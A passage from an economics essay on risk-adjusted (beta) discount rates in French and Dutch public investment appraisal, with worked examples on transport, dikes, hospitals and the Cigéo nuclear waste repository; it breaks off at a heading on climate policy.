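| None | 0.84 |
| Value of time 10% lower | 0.61 |
| Value of time 10% higher | 1.10 |
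| Traffic responds less to GDP (0.7 instead of 1.1) | 0.44 |
| Drivers respond half as strongly to cost differences between roads | 0.20 |
| Drivers respond twice as strongly | 1.57 |
| Project costs 10% higher | 0.32 |

Changing a technical parameter for drivers' choice of road can thus move the result from 0.20 to 1.57. If an analyst used these figures as betas with a 2 percent premium, the two discount rates would differ by 2.7 percentage points. Under the current French formula, a benefit of €100 in 30 years would be worth €62 today at the lower beta and €28 at the higher one.

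This supports the worry about lobbying that Luc Baumstark raised in the French committee, since a sponsor could change the discount rate through a parameter that few outsiders would think to check. Standard betas for each sector limit that freedom. Delache and Le Maître object that they also defeat the purpose of the risk adjustment, which can't help anyone choose between transport projects if they all have the same beta. They are right that a fixed sector beta can't show which of two railways is riskier, but it can still help a government compare a railway with a hospital.

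### The Dutch estimate of 1.5

For the first 35 years, the Netherlands uses a risk-free rate of zero and a risk premium of 2.8 percent, so the standard discount rate, for a beta of 1, is 2.8 percent. It applies a beta of 1.5 to the benefits of relieving congestion, which gives a rate of 4.2 percent. These benefits depend strongly on growth. If the economy is weak, a road might never fill up even without an extra lane, so adding one would save almost no time.

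The previous Dutch group had used a beta of 1.2. The transport ministry's research institute, KiM, could not trace the number's source. Two experts told the Werkgroep discontovoet that it was much too low, one on the basis of option pricing theory. The Werkgroep then sampled 10 road appraisals containing 16 estimates of congestion benefits under two national scenarios, High and Low. On average, the benefits were 2.7 times as large in High. Economic growth was 2.0 percent a year in High and 1.1 percent in Low, a ratio of 1.8. Dividing 2.7 by 1.8 gives a beta of 1.5.

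That division does not give the beta in the discounting formula. Beta compares a percentage difference in benefits with a percentage difference in the level of income, whereas 1.8 is a ratio of growth rates. After 30 years, income would be 81 percent higher than today in High and 39 percent higher in Low, so people in High would be only 1.30 times as rich as people in Low. The elasticity is then

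β = ln(2.7) / ln(1.30) ≈ 3.7

This sum does not appear in the group's report, which gives no horizon for the benefits. The result depends heavily on that horizon.

| Years of different growth | Income in High relative to Low | Implied beta |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.19 | 5.6 |
| 30 | 1.30 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 1.43 | 2.8 |
| 75 | 1.94 | 1.5 |

The group's figure would be right only if the benefits arose after the scenarios' growth rates had differed for about 75 years. The growth rates also appear to be for the whole economy, while beta refers to income per head. If the population grows faster in the High scenario, some of the extra congestion comes from population growth, which makes the elasticity with respect to income per head harder to estimate.

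Two simple cases show that the problem lies in the method, not just in this sample. A benefit equally large in both scenarios has a beta of 0, but the division gives 1/1.8, or about 0.55. A benefit half as large in High as in Low has a negative beta, but the division gives about 0.28. The method can never identify a hedge, which has a negative beta, because both ratios are positive for any measure with positive benefits.

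Putting 3.7 into the Dutch formula, however, would give a discount rate for congestion benefits of more than 10 percent, which is too high. To value the benefit directly from the two scenarios, suppose they are equally likely, γ is 2 and the benefit arrives after 30 years. An extra euro is then worth 1.7 times as much in Low as in High, so the congestion benefit is worth 12 percent less than a safe benefit with the same expected size. This is equivalent to a premium of about 0.4 percentage points a year, compared with the 4.2 points that the Dutch rule adds.

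Delache and Le Maître found a similar result using three scenarios, one of them a crisis in which GDP shrinks by 2 percent a year for ten years. For a project with an elasticity of 2, the equivalent premium was 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. The Dutch premium of 2.8 percent comes from required returns on household wealth and covers far more risk than the gap between two growth scenarios. Multiplying it by an elasticity taken from that gap means assuming that congestion benefits respond in the same way to all the other risks investors care about.

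The evidence for a beta above 1 is better than the evidence for 1.5. In 2003 a Dutch committee calculated a beta of 1.8 to 2.0 for a proposed high-speed line to the east, using historical relationships between the project's variables and the economy. In 2008 the consultancy Rebel Group found stock-market betas of 0.51 to 0.71 for transport companies. An earlier Dutch working group translated these into discount rates of roughly 4 to 6 percent, because the premium on shares is much larger than the one in public appraisal. It also warned against applying them directly to public infrastructure. Both experts consulted in 2025 considered 1.5 defensible, and that figure is best understood as their judgement.

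### Few data, and the wrong kind

KiM found no method that would give a robust beta for several types of infrastructure at reasonable cost. Analysts can estimate a beta for a specific project, but in the Netherlands they have rarely if ever done so since guidance encouraged it in 2004. KiM preferred to show results at the standard rate alongside results with other betas.

Sector statistics are easier to find. *The Discounting Premium Puzzle* (Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng, 2022) compares yearly changes in the output of American sectors with changes in GDP, using data that begin in 1997. The beta is 2.27 for rail transport and −0.32 for hospitals. Little more than two decades of annual data is a weak basis for appraising a railway that may last a century, and the period contains few deep recessions.

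These statistics also don't measure quite what an appraisal needs. Rail output reflects fares, freight volumes and operating costs, while a new line's benefits may consist mostly of time saved by passengers. Hospital output includes routine care that continues through a recession, and is a poor measure of the value of spare beds in a pandemic.

### The objection from finance

The economist François Geerolf (2026), in *Le bêta dans l'évaluation socio-économique publique*, blames the limited use of betas in France partly on missing data and long horizons. Officials also find a single rate simpler and fairer, and explicitly ranking projects by risk is politically sensitive. Geerolf also doubts that governments should use betas at all, because the theory behind them fails in the markets economists developed it for.

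If investors demand a reward for systematic risk, shares with high betas should earn more on average. Geerolf cites a comparison from Ivo Welch's finance textbook in which the fifth of American shares with the lowest betas did better over several decades than the fifth with the highest. Geerolf thinks versions of the theory based on consumption or GDP, which are closer to the public rule, perform even worse.

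Geerolf also cites work by William Goetzmann and Roger Ibbotson on whether past returns overstate the premium. In 1938 one forecaster predicted a premium of 1.5 percent on American shares, but the actual premium over the next five decades was about four times that. The United States had the best-performing stock market among 39 countries studied from 1921 onwards, so a premium estimated from its record may partly reflect good luck.

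Gollier and colleagues answer that they are concerned with how investments should be valued, regardless of how existing, possibly inefficient markets price them. On this view, a project that pays out in bad times should have a lower discount rate even if shareholders ignore its insurance value.

This reply supports the direction of the adjustment but not its size. Without disasters, Gollier and colleagues put the welfare-based premium at only about 0.1 percent. Raising a beta from 1 to 1.7 would then add 0.07 percentage points to the discount rate, which is hardly enough to justify estimating the beta.

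Most of the French premium of 2 percent reflects the risk of rare disasters. That keeps the argument within welfare economics, but it means beta has to measure how a project's benefits respond to a disaster, and the transport betas come from the ordinary relationship between traffic and growth. Nobody knows whether a railway with a beta of 1.7 in normal times would lose benefits at the same rate if GDP fell by a fifth. Delache and Le Maître warn that elasticities become unreliable when growth breaks severely.

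Geerolf's criticism applies more strongly to the Dutch system. The Dutch premium is based on market returns, on the argument that public money could earn those returns elsewhere. If riskier private investments do not earn more, the case for applying 1.5 times the standard premium to congestion benefits is much weaker. The Dutch group could still defend a higher rate on welfare grounds, but it would then have to base the premium on welfare too.

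### What economists recommend

The same paper by Gollier and colleagues reports a survey of economists, run from 8 February to 14 March 2021. They took the top 10 percent of authors in RePEc, an online database of economics research, and emailed the 5,392 whose addresses they found. The first question was whether governments should adjust discount rates to a project's risk. Of the 948 people who answered it, 719 (76 percent) said yes. Among the 663 who completed the survey, the share was 73 percent.

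Fewer than one in five of those invited responded, and those who did rated their familiarity with social discounting at only 3.9 out of 10 on average. Respondents who knew the subject better were no more likely to favour the adjustment, but specialists in macroeconomics and finance were. In France, where the system already existed, 9 of the 39 respondents opposed it, about the same proportion as elsewhere.

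Supporters of risk adjustment then gave discount rates for benefits ten years away, which averaged 3.38 percent for railways, 2.79 percent for hospitals and 2.28 percent for climate measures, compared with 2.30 percent for a risk-free benefit. When asked to compare hospitals with railways directly, 58 percent of these supporters chose the same rate for both.

The average rates for railways and hospitals differ by 0.6 percentage points. With the French premium and the American sector betas, they would differ by 5.2 points. The supporters also put hospitals above the risk-free rate, which implies a positive beta, although Gollier and colleagues estimate a negative one. So most respondents accept the principle of adjusting for risk but would adjust far less than the French formula does. Gollier and colleagues suggest that respondents may not know how strongly such projects affect overall risk,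 or may favour health and climate policy for other reasons. If respondents believe that the premium in public appraisal should be small, that would also explain much of the pattern.

In *Taux d'actualisation intergénérationnel*, a presentation to a France Stratégie conference in September 2022, Gollier cited the survey as scientific support for the French system but concluded that the approach had failed in France since 2012. Gollier's reason was that analysts cannot take the official discount rates and then choose their own model of economic growth to forecast a project's benefits. A traffic model run on a single GDP path breaks this rule, even with the right beta. Gollier proposed a simpler method, first put forward for nuclear waste, in which analysts appraise a project separately in a normal and a bad economic future.

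## Flood protection: benefits that arrive in a disaster

A dike's benefit is the damage it prevents in a flood, so in most years it provides none. French guidance assumes a beta of 1 for flood protection, and Dutch rules discount avoided flood damage at the standard rate. This is about right for most floods. Benefits that arrive in a disaster might suggest a negative beta and a very low discount rate, but few floods are large enough to make a whole country noticeably poorer.

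### From flood probabilities to a yearly benefit

Suppose an area has a 1 in 100 chance of flooding each year and a flood would cause €1 billion of damage. A stronger dike cuts the chance to 1 in 1,000. Expected damage falls from €10 million to €1 million a year, so the dike's benefit is €9 million a year.

Floods differ in severity, so French analysts average the damage over a range of flood scenarios, with and without the project. Maurice and colleagues use separate probabilities for each future year because they expect global warming to make high water more frequent.

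The main Dutch study is *Maatschappelijke kosten-batenanalyse Waterveiligheid 21e eeuw* (2011), a national cost-benefit analysis by the water research institute Deltares. In its model, the best level of protection follows a saw-tooth curve. The flood probability increases gradually as the sea rises, the land sinks and rivers carry more water, then drops when the dikes are reinforced. The timing of reinforcement depends on building costs, potential damage, and economic and population growth. The government's economic research bureau, CPB (2011), reviewed the study and judged the method sound, noting that the benefits include fewer deaths as well as less material damage.

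A lower discount rate gives future damage more weight and so justifies stronger dikes. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch national water agency, commissioned a note on this effect, *Grenzen aan de (over-)vloed*, for an evaluation of the legal flood standards. But some design choices hardly depend on the rate. A study for the Dutch flood-safety network ENW recommends designing for the average expected pace of sea-level rise, and varying the discount rate does not change that recommendation.

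### What determines a dike's beta

Economic growth pushes the beta up, because richer people own more that a flood can destroy. An earlier Dutch advisory group, Werkgroep Discontovoet (2015), pointed out that when growth is high, a dike protects larger homes and house prices also rise. If damage rises in proportion to GDP per head, the benefit has a beta of 1. A flood that makes the whole country poorer pushes the beta down, because the dike then saves money when an extra euro is worth most.

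This insurance value depends on L, the share of national consumption that the flood would destroy. If γ = 2 and everyone shares the loss equally, preventing the flood is worth 1/(1 − L) times the damage. At γ = 2, utility is proportional to −1/c, so avoiding a fall in consumption from c to c(1 − L) gains L/[c(1 − L)] in utility. The same number of euros would be worth only L/c at the normal level of consumption.

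Take a country of 18 million people who each consume €25,000 a year, or €450 billion in total. The table compares the flood from the earlier example with one that causes €45 billion of damage.

| | Local flood | National flood |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | €1 billion | €45 billion |
| Loss per person, if shared | €56 | €2,500 |
| Fall in national consumption | 0.2% | 10% |
| Yearly probability without the dike | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
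| Yearly probability with the dike | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected damage avoided per year | €9 million | €40.5 million |
| The same, including insurance value | €9.02 million | €45 million |

Insurance adds 0.2 percent to the value of preventing the local flood and 11 percent to the value of preventing the national one. The 11 percent is a high estimate, because it is calculated as if the country paid for all the damage out of one year's consumption. If the country borrows abroad and spreads the loss over ten years, consumption is 1 percent lower in each year, and insurance adds about 1 percent.

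The Netherlands is more exposed to flooding than most countries. According to the researchers Wooning and Zwaneveld, its flood defences protect nearly nine million people and about 65 percent of GDP. But a single flood would reach only part of the protected area and destroy only some of what it reached.

Adding 11 percent to a benefit 30 years away has the same effect as lowering the French discount rate from 3.2 to 2.8 percent, or the beta from 1 to about 0.8, with the damage forecast unchanged. For a benefit ten years away, the equivalent beta is about 0.5. For the equivalent beta to reach zero at 30 years, the flood would have to destroy 44 percent of a year's consumption, or 37 percent with the French committee's higher gamma of 2.478. A negative beta would require an even larger loss.

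### When victims bear the loss alone

These calculations assume that the whole country shares the damage. If instead 100,000 people bear the local flood's damage without compensation, each loses €10,000, or 40 percent of a year's consumption. Preventing the flood is then worth 1.67 times the damage, which gives the local flood a much higher insurance value, relative to its damage, than the national one.

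This extra value does not depend on beta, because the victims suffer whether or not the rest of the country is doing well. An analyst should add it to the value of the avoided damage. Lowering the discount rate instead would make the adjustment grow with every year of delay.

The 2015 Werkgroep Discontovoet gave a dike breach that endangers lives as an example of a risk that people cannot insure against. It concluded that such risks need a different valuation, but did not turn this into a special discount rate for flood protection.

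### The Dutch rules for dikes

The 2015 report leaves it unclear which discount rate applied to dikes. Its chapter on policy areas covers infrastructure, climate, nature, health and education, but has no section on flood protection. The group recommended a standard rate of 3 percent, and 4.5 percent for physical investments with high fixed costs. Dikes have high fixed costs, but the group's examples were transport links, energy networks, power stations and ports. The group justified the higher rate by arguing that fixed costs make net benefits more sensitive to changes in use, but the need for protection from the sea does not fall in a slump as travel does.

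In 2020 the next group replaced the rates for policy areas with rules for types of costs and benefits. Avoided flood damage fell under the standard rate, then 2.25 percent, because neither the higher rate for benefits such as congestion relief nor the lower rate for certain fixed costs covered it. The 2025 Werkgroep discontovoet kept this structure and named dikes as an example of infrastructure with "unavoidable" costs, meaning fixed costs that the state cannot recover by putting the investment to another use. It recommended the following rates, intended to apply from January 2026:

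| | First 35 years | Later years | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided flood damage | 2.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Construction, maintenance and necessary replacement | 2.2% | 1.4% | 0.8 |

The lower rate on costs makes dikes look less worthwhile. Over a century, €1 million a year has a present value of €36.6 million if it is avoided damage, but €44.1 million if it is maintenance. If both stay constant, avoided damage must be a fifth larger than maintenance to cover it. If avoided damage instead starts level with maintenance and grows by about half a percent a year, the two have roughly the same present value.

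The lower rate on costs makes sense because a dike needs maintenance in bad times too. A similar argument applies to the benefits of a dike that prevents a national disaster, but the Dutch rules have no lower rate for benefits. Their only special rate for benefits is a higher one, used mainly for congestion relief.

### French flood-prevention programmes

The French note by Maurice and colleagues covers the state's flood-prevention programmes, known as PAPI. A 2018 ecology ministry guide had set discount rates of 2.5 percent until 2070 and 1.5 percent afterwards for projects that manage natural hazards. Those were the risk-free rates in the 2013 formula, so using them amounted to assuming a beta of 0. The new note recommends a constant 1.6 percent.

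This figure is lower than the old one even though the assumed beta has risen to 1. It is the discount rate of 3.2 percent minus the 1.6 percent a year by which expected benefits grow, so analysts should apply it to damage valued at today's level of wealth. They should use the full 3.2 percent if their forecast already includes growing wealth behind the dike.

The note's example is a small dike that costs €80,000 a year for five years and then prevents €52,000 of damage a year until year 50. Its net present value is about €1.19 million. The next table shows results under other assumptions.

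| Assumption | Rate applied to constant amounts | Net present value |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 guide | 2.5%, then 1.5% after 2070 | €0.90 million |
| 2025 note, beta of 1 | 1.6% | €1.19 million |
| Beta of 0 under the 2021 formulas | 1.2% | €1.35 million |
| Beta of 1, leaving out growth | 3.2% | €0.72 million |
| Beta of −1 for damage and 1 for costs | −0.1% for damage, 1.6% for costs | €2.07 million |

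The new guidance raises the value of this dike by about a third. Treating the dike as a strong hedge would raise its value by another three quarters, but that treatment would be hard to justify for a dike that costs €400,000.

Maurice and colleagues chose a beta of 1 because it is the committee's default when the beta is unknown, and they call for studies of French flood damage over time to check it. They use the same beta for costs to keep the calculation simple, whereas French transport appraisals have used 0.5. A beta near 1 is a sensible guess for programmes that protect particular areas, since floods there would rarely affect national consumption much.

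The note's range for testing the rate on benefits, from 1.2 to 3.2 percent, is harder to defend. Under the 2021 formulas, the difference between the discount rate and benefit growth never exceeds about 1.6 percent for any beta. A rate of 3.2 percent combines the discount rate for a beta of 1 with damage that does not grow, which contradicts a beta of 1. The bottom of the range corresponds to a beta of 0, so the range also leaves out moderate hedges, such as a beta of −0.5, where the difference would be about 0.7 percent.

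### Hospitals, strategic stocks and negative betas

Neither the French flood guidance nor the Dutch reports of 2015 and 2025 give any protective measure a negative beta. The French formula has allowed negative betas since 2013, and the 2015 Dutch group accepted in principle that a project is more attractive if it pays off when the economy does badly. An individual appraisal may have used one, but that would be unusual in France, where most sectors outside transport use the default beta of 1.

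Any negative beta would cause a practical problem in the Dutch system, because the risk-free rate is zero and the discount rate would become negative. The 2015 group had already warned that at a rate of zero, a safe benefit that continues forever has an infinite value, and it asked for a more thorough analysis in such cases.

In his 2022 presentation, Gollier named hospitals, strategic stocks and prevention as cases where insurance value matters, but gave no figures. The nearest thing to an official French figure is Pierre Fery's health beta of −0.24, which would give a discount rate of 0.7 percent under the current formula. In the Netherlands, the 2015 group considered the beta of health too uncertain to justify a special rate and recommended the standard 3 percent for costs and benefits. It applied the same rate to the value of lives saved, which is also part of a dike's benefit.

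A hospital appraisal could value routine treatment and spare intensive-care beds separately, and count insurance only for the spare beds.

Suppose a pandemic cuts consumption by 5 percent. Spare beds or a stock of masks would provide benefits while people are poorer, even though they would not prevent the fall in consumption. At γ = 2, a small benefit then is worth (1 − 0.05)^(−2), or 1.11, times as much as in a normal year. If consumption falls by 21 percent, as in the average disaster in the French committee's model, the factor is 1.79 at the committee's own γ. For a stock of medicine used in a regional outbreak with little effect on the national economy, the factor would be close to 1.

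An oil reserve acts as a hedge when it pays off in bad times, such as when a war cuts off supplies and causes a recession. But oil can also become scarce and expensive because the world economy is booming, and paying off in those good times raises the reserve's beta.

The probability of needing a reserve often matters more than its beta. If the yearly chance of a severe pandemic is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the expected benefit of spare beds doubles, a larger change than either insurance factor would make.

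## Nuclear waste in France: appraising good and bad futures separately

Like most floods, a leak from a nuclear waste store would do mainly local damage. But it would be most likely in a society that had become too poor or disorganised to look after the store. The benefit of preventing a leak would therefore come mostly in bad times, even though the leak would not cause them.

France plans to bury its most dangerous radioactive waste about 500 metres underground, in a layer of clay on the border of the Meuse and Haute-Marne departments. This waste makes up about 3 percent of the volume of French radioactive waste but 99.8 percent of its radioactivity, according to *Évaluation socioéconomique du projet global Cigéo* (2020), the appraisal by Andra, the national radioactive waste agency. Some of it will stay radioactive for hundreds of thousands of years. The repository, called Cigéo, has an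 official cost of €25 billion and would close around 2150. After that, the clay would contain the waste without human help.

The obvious alternative to Cigéo is to leave the waste in surface stores, which is much cheaper over the next century. This is safe as long as people guard the stores, repair the containers and rebuild the installations when they wear out. Whether Cigéo is worth its cost depends on how much France values protecting a future society that can no longer do this work.

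### Andra's appraisal

Andra compared four options up to 2600. Option 1 is to build Cigéo. Options 2 and 3 also begin building it, but continue research into another permanent solution, such as boreholes several kilometres deep. Option 4 postpones Cigéo and relies on research. If the research fails and the site is no longer available, later generations have to keep renewing the surface stores.

The agency calculated the results for two scenarios. In the "OK" scenario, growth continues and institutions keep enforcing safety standards. In the "KO" scenario, growth fades to zero, institutions weaken and accidents become more likely. Each scenario had a high, an intermediate and a low discount rate, all falling in steps over time. *L'évaluation socioéconomique du projet de très long terme Cigéo* (Butty, 2022) gives upper limits for the OK scenario of 4.5 or 5.5 percent for the high rate and 2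 percent for the low rate. The limits in the KO scenario were about one percentage point lower.

Options 2 and 3 were always worse than Cigéo. Option 4 cost least in the OK scenario at the high and intermediate rates, and Cigéo cost least in the other four of the six cases.

Andra then calculated how much extra value a decision-maker would have to place on permanent safety for Cigéo to come out ahead at every discount rate. With a 10 percent probability of the KO scenario, this was €7.9 billion, or €118 per inhabitant. In a press release, Andra (2021) described this as insurance with a one-off cost of around €100 per person. But the figure only measures the gap that Cigéo had to make up, so it is not independent evidence that the protection is worth that much.

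de Brux, Geoffron and colleagues, who contributed to the appraisal, concede that the two scenarios are something of a caricature. They maintain that burial is the best choice at a reasonable discount rate.

### The reviewers' objections

The government's investment secretariat commissioned an independent review. In that review, *Contre-expertise de l'évaluation socioéconomique du projet de CIGÉO*, Bouttes, Gollier and colleagues (2021) supported Cigéo but rejected much of the reasoning behind Andra's appraisal.

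They objected that Andra had spent most of its effort comparing Cigéo with boreholes, an immature technology whose cost estimate came from a single unpublished doctoral thesis. The realistic alternative, permanent surface storage, appeared only as a possible outcome of option 4. Andra had also simulated uncertainty in borehole costs by drawing them evenly from 80 to 150 percent of the original estimate. But it then compared only average costs, so the simulation did little more than raise the estimated cost of boreholes by 15 percent.

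More fundamentally, Andra appraised each scenario as if the government already knew which one would occur. The government has to choose without knowing, and Cigéo's insurance value comes from that uncertainty. The discount rates also didn't match the scenarios. They included a premium for systematic risk, although growth within each scenario was certain, and came from a formula that assumed different growth. The reviewers thought this made the rates too high, which favoured storage.

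They then compared Cigéo directly with permanent storage, assuming that costs rise by 0.8 percent when GDP is 1 percent higher. The table shows discounted costs in billions of euros.

| Assumption | Cigéo | Permanent storage |
|---|---|---|
| French discounting formula of 2013 | 10.1 | 1.9 |
| Certain growth of 1.24% a year | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| The same growth until 2100, then a 10% chance of permanent decline at 0.5% a year | 13.4 | Infinite |
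| Occasional periods of decline, storage costs only | 13.6 | 9.3 |
| Occasional periods of decline, including damage from neglected stores | 13.6 | 17.9 |

The cost is infinite because a permanent decline of 0.5 percent a year gives a discount rate of −1 percent, while storage costs fall by only 0.4 percent a year. Each later year therefore adds more to the total than the one before. The total would be infinite even if the probability of decline were 0.1 percent. The reviewers considered this model too crude and replaced it with one in which periods of decline begin about once in a thousand years and last a century on average.

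In that model, storage is still cheaper than Cigéo until the reviewers add €500 million of health and environmental damage for each year of decline. They called this estimate hazardous and calculated that Cigéo is cheaper if the damage exceeds €250 million a year. Storage costs €100 million a year in the model but €61 million in a rough calculation elsewhere in the review. At the lower cost, the damage would have to exceed about €460 million a year.

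The result also depends on how poor people become. If the economy stagnates in bad periods instead of shrinking, storage is still the better option even with the damage included, because future generations would be richer than people today. In Andra's own KO scenario, GDP levels off at 1.75 times its present level.

### How the method works

Two of the reviewers, Gollier and Pommeret, developed this approach into a general method with Cherbonnier in *Stress discounting* (2025). The analyst describes a central scenario and a stress scenario, gives each a probability, calculates the project's net present value in both and takes the probability-weighted average.

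The method follows from the present-value formula behind the ordinary discount rate. If consumption grows at a known rate g within a scenario, the factor (c_t/c₀)^(−γ) in that formula equals e^(−γgt). The discount rate for that scenario is then

r = δ + γg

This is the Ramsey rule without its terms for uncertainty. With a probability p of the stress scenario, the present value is

PV = (1 − p) · F_central · e^(−r_central · t) + p · F_stress · e^(−r_stress · t)

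If the stress scenario begins with a sudden loss of a share L of consumption, the analyst also multiplies the second term by (1 − L)^(−γ), because each euro is worth more after the loss.

The analyst enters the benefits in good and bad times directly, so no beta is needed. Neither scenario needs a risk premium, because consumption follows a known path within each. The difference between the two discount rates gives more weight to benefits that arrive when people are poor.

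This is useful for Cigéo, whose beta would be hard to estimate. *Carbon pricing and stress discounting* (Cherbonnier and Pommeret, 2023) gives deep disposal of nuclear waste as an example of a project with a negative beta. But Cigéo also saves future storage costs, which are higher in a richer society and so have a positive beta. The balance between these benefits changes over the centuries, and so would the project's overall beta.

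### A worked example

Suppose permanent disposal costs €1 billion today. Without it, a prosperous society must spend €4 billion on a new store in 100 years. In the stress scenario, nobody replaces the store and contamination causes €10 billion of damage at that date. Also suppose there is no impatience and γ is 2.

| | Central scenario | Stress scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in consumption | 1.5% | 0% |
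| Discount rate | 3% | 0% |
| Cost avoided in year 100 | €4 billion | €10 billion |
| Present value of that cost | €0.2 billion | €10 billion |
| Net present value of disposal | −€0.8 billion | €9 billion |

Disposal loses in the central scenario and wins in the stress scenario. The weighted average is zero when

(1 − p) · 0.8 = p · 9

which gives a probability of about 8 percent. Above that, disposal is worth its cost.

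If the avoided cost were €4 billion in both scenarios, the break-even probability would be 21 percent. So the possibility of a poorer future favours disposal even if the avoided cost is no larger in that future. The reviewers call this the prudential argument. The extra damage in the stress scenario lowers the break-even probability from 21 to 8 percent, which adds an insurance argument.

At a 10 percent probability, the expected benefit is €4.6 billion. Its present value is €1.18 billion, which implies a single discount rate of 1.4 percent. At the French default rate of 3.2 percent, its present value would be only €0.2 billion, and the government would reject disposal.

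The result is very sensitive to growth in the stress scenario. If consumption shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, the discount rate is −1 percent and the break-even probability falls to 3 percent. If consumption grows by 0.5 percent a year, the break-even probability is 23 percent. An analyst could therefore get a preferred answer by changing only the growth assumption and leaving the probability as it is.

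### Cigéo under the new method

In their illustration, Cherbonnier and colleagues assume 2 percent annual growth in the central scenario. In the stress scenario, which has a probability of 4.36 percent, consumption halves at once and then grows by 0.2 percent a year. With γ at 2, the discount rate is 4 percent in the central scenario and 0.4 percent in the stress scenario, where every amount is also multiplied by four. A euro in 50 years is worth €0.14 today in the central scenario and €3.27 in the stress scenario.

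The next table gives their discounted costs for Cigéo and storage, in billions of euros. They had no estimate of the damage, so they chose €150 million a year as an illustration.

| | Central scenario | Stress scenario | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigéo | 10.2 | 51.7 | 12.0 |
| Storage, costs only | 4.2 | 95.1 | 8.2 |
| Storage, including damage | 4.2 | 242.2 | 14.6 |

These figures imply that Cigéo is the better choice if the stress scenario has a probability above 3 percent. Without the damage, the probability would have to exceed 12 percent. At the assumed probability of 4.36 percent, Cigéo is the better choice only if the damage is at least €89 million a year.

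The method's least realistic feature is that its stress scenario begins immediately. Gollier conceded in his 2022 presentation that the method assumes all uncertainty about the economy will disappear "tomorrow", and defended this as a trade-off between simplicity and efficiency. As a result, the method discounts a safe benefit due next year at about −9 percent, because consumption may have halved by then.

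Cherbonnier and colleagues also tested a version in which the two scenarios separate only after 20 years. They stress that the ranking stays the same, but Cigéo's advantage shrinks from €2.6 billion to €0.3 billion. The break-even probability rises to about 4.2 percent, just below the 4.36 percent they assume. The timing of the disaster in the next few decades therefore matters a great deal, even over a horizon of many centuries.

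An immediate disaster creates another difficulty, because Cigéo needs more than a century of construction and operation before it can close. In the calculation, a society too weak to maintain surface stores would still pay for the repository, fill it and seal it. If the work stopped halfway, France could bear most of Cigéo's early costs and much of the damage from neglected storage. Disposal protects best against a collapse after closure, and discounting in the central scenario makes storage costs that far in the future small.

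The comparison between building Cigéo now and never building it also leaves out the option of waiting. Andra found that a delay of 10 or 20 years would reduce the discounted cost, even after paying for the extra storage, but rejected the delay because France might lose the site. The reviewers agreed, and also cited the possible loss of industrial skills and the small chance of an early collapse. These concerns are reasonable, but they are separate from the case for permanent disposal and should have their own probabilities.

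Cigéo's cost is uncertain too. Van Evert (2025), in *Cost of French nuclear waste repository raises up to 38 billion*, reports a newer Andra estimate of €26.1 to €37.5 billion at 2012 prices. The upper figure is about 47 percent above the €25.5 billion used in these calculations, before any adjustment for inflation. If Cigéo's cost in each year were higher by that proportion, storage at its present estimated cost would be cheaper than Cigéo, both in this model and in the reviewers' model with occasional periods of decline. The reviewers had already warned that Cigéo's advantage was small and depended on controlling its cost.

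### Choosing the probability

Cherbonnier and colleagues chose the probability of 4.36 percent and the growth rate of 0.2 percent to make the method give a risk-free rate of 2 percent for a benefit 100 years away and a risk premium of about 2 percent at 200 years, not to forecast economic collapse. They describe the numbers as illustrative and leave the final choice to public authorities.

Discount rates alone are not enough to determine how likely a disaster is. In a version with three scenarios, also fitted to long-run discount rates, the probability that consumption halves is only 0.6 percent, and the probability of slow growth without an initial fall is 16 percent. The two versions give similar values to projects with a positive beta, but the three-scenario version gives a lower value to hedges, so the choice between them matters most for measures that pay off in disasters.

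Cherbonnier and colleagues checked their method against two more complex disaster models. For a benefit 15 years away, the results differed by less than 10 percent at betas from −1 to 3. Those models are poorly suited to long horizons, so this is weak evidence about a repository. They also find large errors in the French formula, but they combine the official discount rates with 2 percent growth, while the committee that set those rates assumed 1.15 percent.

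The French expert committee discussed the method in June 2022. France Stratégie's minutes, *Comité d'experts des méthodes d'évaluation socioéconomique des investissements publics* (2022), describe it as an academic proposal that could complement betas. Members thought choosing the probabilities would be delicate. A working group suggested that transport appraisals use a standard stress scenario for all projects and leave any probabilities to politicians.

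A standard scenario would give sponsors less room to choose favourable assumptions, but they would still have to estimate their project's effects in it. For Cigéo, the decisive figure of €150 million in yearly damage is itself an assumption. Reporting the break-even probability alongside the result would help by showing readers how likely the bad future must be for the project to break even, without requiring them to accept an official probability.

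### The Dutch advice to keep one rate

Dutch appraisals already calculate costs and benefits under separate growth scenarios, but use the same discount rate in each. In *Discontovoet en scenario's in MKBA's*, a note from two government planning bureaus for the 2020 discounting group, Hof, Renes and Romijn (2020) consider varying the rate by scenario. They accept that a richer future calls for a higher rate. With average parameter values from the 2015 Dutch report, they calculate a rate of 4.0 percent for 2 percent growth and 2.5 percent for 1 percent growth.

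They nevertheless recommend one rate, because they found no suitable evidence for setting a separate rate in each scenario. Faster growth might come with a worse environment or more inequality, so people would not necessarily be better off in every respect. They propose a sensitivity test that raises the rate in the high-growth scenario and lowers it in the low-growth scenario by up to 0.75 percentage points. If the test changes the sign of the net present value or the ranking of measures, the analyst should investigate further.

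This is a sensible compromise for ordinary growth scenarios and moderate horizons. Lowering the current Dutch standard rate by 0.6 points raises the value of a benefit in 30 years by 19 percent, which is less than the uncertainty in many benefit forecasts. But the error always goes in the same direction because, as Hof and colleagues point out, a single rate gives too much weight to results in the richer future relative to the poorer one. So measures that work best in bad times, such as some employment programmes, look worse than they should.

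The error is much larger for a disaster scenario. The table applies the Dutch discount rates recommended for 2026 to the earlier example of permanent disposal.

| Discount rates | Break-even probability of the stress scenario |
|---|---|
| Dutch standard rate in both scenarios | 73% |
| Dutch rate plus 0.6 points in the central scenario and minus 0.6 in the stress scenario | 39% |
| Ramsey rate for each scenario | 8% |

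Part of the difference comes from the Dutch risk premium, which makes up the entire standard rate. Applying this premium within a stress scenario adjusts for systematic risk in a calculation that already assumes the bad outcome. It also lowers the value of benefits that reduce that risk.

The planning bureaus designed their test for futures with somewhat faster or slower growth, and did not propose it for a collapse. In 2025, the Werkgroep discontovoet recommended making the test optional, so that analysts would no longer have to vary the discount rate when growth differs between scenarios. It suggested the 0.6-point adjustment for those who still want to do so.

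## Climate policy: why preventing damage can have a positive beta

Economic growth makes climate damage worse in two ways. Richer people have more for a storm or drought to destroy, and a growing economy usually burns more fuel, which adds to warming. But severe damage also makes people poorer. Economists have therefore disagreed about whether cutting emissions brings the largest benefits in a poorer future or a richer one, and so about whether its beta is negative or positive.

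### The case for each sign

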